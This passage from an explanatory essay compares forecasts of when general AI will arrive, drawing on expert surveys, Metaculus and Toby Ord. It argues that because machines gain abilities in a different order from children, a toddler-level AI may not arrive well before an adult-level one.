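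| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Beating top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus users | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| July 2026 | Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world and has doubled the pace of science | 2038 |

None of these people forecast when a machine would match a two-year-old, so nobody can say whether such a machine would be early. The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 for machines that do every *task* better than people, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every *occupation*, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

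Forecasts based on computing power have a mixed record. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that in 1988 Moravec expected AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s. Moravec's first date was much too early. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates are only a few years earlier than the current Metaculus date, and it is too soon to call them wrong.

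Metaculus comes closest to forecasting an interval. It has a separate question about "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a short list of tests that a computer can take without a body, including an old video game. The median for that is August 2028, about four years before the date for a general system. According to Longterm Wiki, the general system must also get through a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, and must be able to control a robot. Forecasters therefore expect about four years to pass between good scores on chosen tests and something nearer to a full range of abilities. (Subtracting one median from another gives only a rough estimate of the gap.)

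### A child's age as a scale

All these intervals assume that machines reach a toddler's level before an adult's. In many areas the order has been reversed, and machines are far better at mathematics than at household chores. In 2017 Slate Star Codex described self-driving cars as better than people at some parts of driving and worse at others. A car's average skill might fall within the human range, but no human driver has that mixture of abilities.

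The order matters for the length of the gap. A machine has a toddler's range only when it has the last of a toddler's abilities, and an adult's range only when it has the last of an adult's. Nearly everything a toddler can do is also on the adult's list, so

gap = latest date on the adult's list − latest date on the toddler's list

Suppose machines do original mathematics in 2026, run a company in 2031, handle unfamiliar objects as well as a toddler in 2034, and nurse a patient in 2036. The adult-level system then comes two years after the toddler-level one, because nursing is the only one of these adult skills still missing in 2034. If nursing turned out to be easy once a robot had good hands, the same machine would reach both levels at once, and anyone waiting for an artificial two-year-old as an early warning would not get one.

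Age would be a better measure for a single learner that started with few abilities and acquired more in roughly the order a child does. Its developers could check whether each further year of development took about as much experience as it takes a child. If it did, they would have good reason to expect adult-level ability after about ten times the toddler's experience, and the 1.4-year calculation would apply.
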